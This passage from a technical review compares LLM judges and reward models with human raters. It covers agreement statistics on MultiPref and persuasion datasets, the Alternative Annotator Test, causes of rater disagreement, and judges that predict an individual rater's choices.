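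This may be one reason a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better chatbot. Lee and colleagues found that the reward model trained on human summary votes was 5 points more accurate than the one trained on L's labels, but evaluators liked the resulting summaries equally well. On harmless dialogue, the reward model trained on human votes was 2.4 points more accurate, yet evaluators rated 76% of its chatbot's responses harmless, compared with 88% for the chatbot trained on AI labels.

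## The strongest judges on close comparisons

A developer without human votes to train a small judge has to rely on a general-purpose model. Results from 2025 and 2026 only partly support the idea that newer, larger models judge better when both responses are good. The best judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, but several recent judges do no better than open-weight models of 12 to 14 billion parameters.

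### Recent judges on real user requests

MultiPref is a set of 10,000 pairs of chatbot responses, mostly to requests from real users, with four human votes per pair. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) ran 11 judges on 300 of these pairs. For each pair, they drew three human votes, replaced one with the judge's vote, and measured how Krippendorff's alpha changed. With three human votes per pair, alpha was 0.28.

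A panel of three contains three possible couples of voters. Once the judge replaces a person, one couple is still two people and the other two pair the judge with a person. If h is the human alpha, m the alpha of the mixed panel and x the alpha between the judge and one person, then approximately

m ≈ (h + 2x)/3, which gives x ≈ (3m − h)/2

Google and OpenAI have not published the sizes of their models, so the table goes by year of release instead of size.

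| Judge | Released | Alpha of the mixed panel | Implied alpha, judge and one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2024 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2025 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2025 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2025 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2026 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
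| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2026 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2026 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2026 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Three people | – | 0.28 | 0.28 |

If every vote had named a winner, an alpha of 0.28 would mean that two people agreed on 64% of pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro would agree with a person on 68% of pairs, and the GPT-5.6 judges would agree with a person on 61%. The highest rate a judge could reach would be between 64% and 76%. These percentages are rough because MultiPref's raters could also call ties.

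Agreement rose with size among the small models, with the implied alpha increasing from 0.07 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.24 for Gemma 3 12B. The two GPT-5.6 models, presumably far larger, scored about the same as Gemma 3 12B. Google's three models rank in the order of size their names suggest, with Pro first, then Flash, then Flash-Lite, even though Pro is the oldest. Size may therefore still help within one developer's range, but with 300 pairs the differences between these models could be due to chance.

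The larger judges did worse on another dataset, where people judged persuasiveness. Human alpha was 0.31, higher than on MultiPref, but the mixed panels scored only 0.01 to 0.18. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 14B did best. Gemini 3.1 Pro's panel scored 0.06, which implies that the model agreed with individual people slightly less often than chance. As with counterspeech, larger models may share a standard that differs from the raters'.

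Order effects also remain when two responses are nearly the same, even after three years of larger models. The most stable of the eight zero-shot judges in *LLMAdBench* still changed about a quarter of their verdicts when the two versions of an answer swapped places. In 2023, GPT-4 changed its verdict after the same swap on 35% of near-identical MT-Bench answers. The tasks differ too much to measure progress precisely.

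Judges agree with experts more often when one system is usually better. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts judged each of 100 comparisons between a newly trained model and another model. GPT-5-Thinking matched the experts' majority vote on overall preference 75.3% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%. Their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were further apart, at 0.44 and 0.27. These figures imply chance agreement of about 56% for GPT-5-Thinking and 64% for Gemini, so the experts probably favored one system, and Gemini probably chose that system more often. Combining three judges lowered agreement to 69.2%, but the margin of error is about 9 points, so the ranking of the judges is uncertain.

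### Why raters disagree about good responses

Raters sometimes disagree because one of them misses a mistake or clicks too fast. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for other causes in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset of 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. They called a pair diverging if raters preferred different responses, leaving out pairs on which all the votes were ties or slight preferences. They found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging, and sorted samples of these pairs by cause. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

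| Cause | Example or description | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other starts acting as one | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or text under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in writing | Two recipes for refried beans in nonsense verse | 14% | 22% |
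| Complexity | A technical or a simple account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Ability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum or decline | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | A gentle correction or a flat apology | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

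Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste or an unclear request influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Sorting the causes also took judgment, and when three of the researchers labeled 50 new examples from each dataset, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6.

Vote counts alone can't show whether raters disagree because of taste, carelessness or an unclear request. Suppose 70% of raters choose the shorter of two responses. The other 30% may prefer the longer one, or they may have clicked the wrong button. In both cases, a judge that reads only the text can match at most 70% of the votes. A judge that knew each rater's tastes could do better in the first case, but only more careful raters would help in the second. If the request was unclear, the person who wrote it could explain what they meant.

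Ideally, a judge would call a tie when people are divided. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from Chatbot Arena questions. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner about as often when raters' preferences diverged (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed on the winner (73.1%). It also named a winner on 42.6% of the pairs that most raters had called a tie.

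The judge also consistently preferred some kinds of response over others. When raters were split between a response that complied with a risky request and one that refused, it chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On underspecified requests, a judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to responses that asked the user to clarify. A chatbot trained to ask first would lose points even on requests where many people want it to ask.

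Larger reward models did not match these votes more often. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MultiPref, and it matched individual votes on held-out pairs 66.3% of the time. Two leading reward models that they did not train on MultiPref reached 65.1% with 27 billion parameters and 63.8% with 70 billion. The 8-billion-parameter model had the advantage of learning from the same pool of raters, but of the two models without that advantage, the smaller one also scored higher.

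A model can learn to some extent which pairs of responses will divide people. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. On MultiPref, it ranked a pair with strongly opposed votes as more divisive than another pair 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than guessing.

### How 56% and 72% fit together

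In the persuasion study in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model of unpublished size, agreed with the human majority about which argument was more persuasive in 36 of 50 pairs (72.0%). Two people agreed with each other 56.0% of the time. All the arguments supported a ban on single-use plastics. The study recruited 288 people through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, and each person judged 10 pairs, so each pair received about 58 votes.

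If every pair split its voters in the same proportion, 56% agreement would require a 67–33 split, since 0.67² + 0.33² ≈ 0.56. A typical participant would then choose the popular argument 67% of the time, and this is the figure to set beside the judge's 72%. The judge's agreement with one randomly drawn participant would be

0.72 · 0.67 + 0.28 · 0.33 ≈ 58%

The judge's apparent 16-point lead over a typical participant shrinks to 5 points when both are compared with the majority and to 2 points when both are compared with a single person. With 50 pairs, the 72% also has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the judge may be no better.

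*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) also found that its judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the human majority more often than two people agreed with each other. The paper warns that this comparison isn't symmetric.

### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a four-step procedure that scores the person and the judge against the same reference.

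1. Set one person aside. For each item that this person labeled, find the share of the remaining raters who chose the same label as the person, and the share who chose the same label as the judge.
2. Count how often the judge's share is at least as large as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as large as the judge's. If the shares are equal, the item counts for both.
3. Test whether the judge's count, as a proportion, is significantly higher than the person's minus an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
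4. Put the person back and repeat with everyone else, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Averaging the judge's proportions from step 2 gives the advantage probability, which is 0.841 for GPT-5-mini in the persuasion study. This is not an 84% agreement rate. When the judge and the person choose the same argument, their shares are equal and the judge gets credit. It loses only when the two differ and most of the others side with the person:

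advantage probability = 1 − P(judge and person differ, and most others side with the person)

A randomly chosen participant in the judge's place would differ from the person 44% of the time and be on the less popular side in about half of those cases, for a score of 0.78. Under the equal-split assumption, a coin flip would score about 0.66, because it differs from the person half the time and the person is on the popular side in 67% of those cases. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always took the majority's side would score 1. GPT-5-mini's score of 0.841 is therefore moderately better than a typical participant's.

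The judge lost to the person in 15.9% of cases, all of them on the 28% of pairs where it opposed the majority. The majority's average share of the vote on those pairs was therefore roughly 57% (0.159 / 0.28), so most of the judge's misses came where people were almost evenly split and neither answer was clearly better.

Calderon and colleagues ran six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them under some prompting method. For MT-Bench, one of the hardest datasets, they used 120 comparisons judged by three experts, who agreed with one another 66% of the time with ties kept. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68%, the two Gemini 1.5 models on 62% and GPT-4o mini on 60%, while open models from Meta and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 52% to 54%. With the basic prompt, none of the six won against even one expert. GPT-4o's 68% doesn't show that it agreed with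 the experts more than they agreed with one another, because it measures agreement with their majority and the 66% measures agreement between individual experts. Each expert judged only about 82 of the comparisons, so a judge slightly worse than the experts could fail for lack of data.

The procedure tests the judge against each person separately, so it needs enough labels from each one. Ten judgments per participant, as in the persuasion study, leave very little statistical power. Omar and colleagues designed their mixed-panel method, which ignores who cast each vote, for this situation. A judge passes if replacing one of three human votes with the judge's raises disagreement by no more than 10%, allowing for sampling error. Human alpha on MultiPref is 0.28, so disagreement is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72, and alpha may fall by 0.07, to about 0.21. Four judges in the table above, all with 8 billion parameters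 or fewer, fall below that threshold even before allowing for sampling error.

Omar and colleagues checked the method on a set of images with known correct labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as an average person, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Across all their datasets, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 with at least one prompt, while the GPT-5.6 judges passed on 8 and 9 of 17, and Gemma 3 12B passed on 8 of 17.

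Passing means little when people barely agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the method only when alpha is at least 0.2. The persuasion study's alpha was 0.118, so a pass there would be weak evidence.

Both procedures also favor judges that side with the majority. Omar and colleagues examined a dataset of safety ratings whose raters fall into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four judges passed with all raters pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed within every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and both GPT-5.6 models failed among Latinx raters.

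### Predicting one rater's choice

If differences in taste cause much of the disagreement, information about the rater could raise agreement above the limit for a judge that reads only the text. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 trained annotators and 4,200 judgments of Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue data. Annotators chose the first response, the second or neutral. Before predicting an annotator's choice, a model read up to eight of that person's earlier judgments. Some prompts added the person's spoken explanation of each judgment, recorded afterwards while they watched a replay of their session. Others added a log of the person's actions on the page.

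He et al. report that a rater dissented from the majority label of three raters 20.2% of the time on harmlessness and 23.3% on helpfulness. When raters split 2–1, one of the three dissents and two of the three possible pairs disagree, so two raters disagree twice as often as a rater dissents. Two raters therefore gave the same label at most about 60% of the time on harmlessness and 53% on helpfulness, or less if some items split three ways.

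| Source of the prediction | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Zero-shot judge, average of four models | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judge with the rater's earlier judgments, average of all setups | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight judgments and explanations | 58.1% | 55.8% |
| Another rater, at most | 60% | 53% |

The Claude 3.5 Sonnet setup gained 9.9 points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness over the same model without examples. It is the best of many setups on harmlessness, so luck probably inflates that result. To check whether any examples would have helped as much, He and colleagues replaced the rater's judgments with someone else's. The rater's own examples did better by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. So much of the harmlessness gain came from having examples of the task, and a smaller part came from using the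 rater's own judgments.

The choice of model mattered less than the information it was given. The average spread in accuracy between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon's Nova Premier was 3.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness, while the spread between kinds of information was 4.8 and 4.5 points. Explanations helped most, and the activity logs usually lowered accuracy. Going from one example to four raised accuracy by 5.6 points on harmlessness and 2.8 on helpfulness, but going to eight added almost nothing. These comparisons don't vary size within one model family, so they support the idea that information can help where size does not, but they don't test it directly.

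A much simpler method, always predicting each person's most frequent label, did about as well as the average setup. It was 1.9 points more accurate on harmlessness and 4.2 points less accurate on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant. Some people choose neutral far more often than others. Among the ten annotators who did both tasks, the rates of neutral choices on the two were strongly correlated (r = 0.73). The prompts balanced neutral and decided examples wherever possible, so the examples didn't show the model how often each person chose neutral.

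The clearest test of whether a judge captures an individual rater's preferences is its accuracy on judgments where the rater went against the majority, since a judge that always predicts the majority gets all of these wrong. The average setup got 36.7% of them right on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness, while random guessing among the three labels would get 33%. He and colleagues found other signs that the predictions followed the individual, and they describe the signal as real but modest.

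The annotators' explanations took about five times as long to collect as the activity logs, which limits their use for large-scale labeling. He and colleagues did not retest their annotators, so the highest accuracy a personal judge could reach is unknown. It depends on how often people make the same choice when they see the same pair again.
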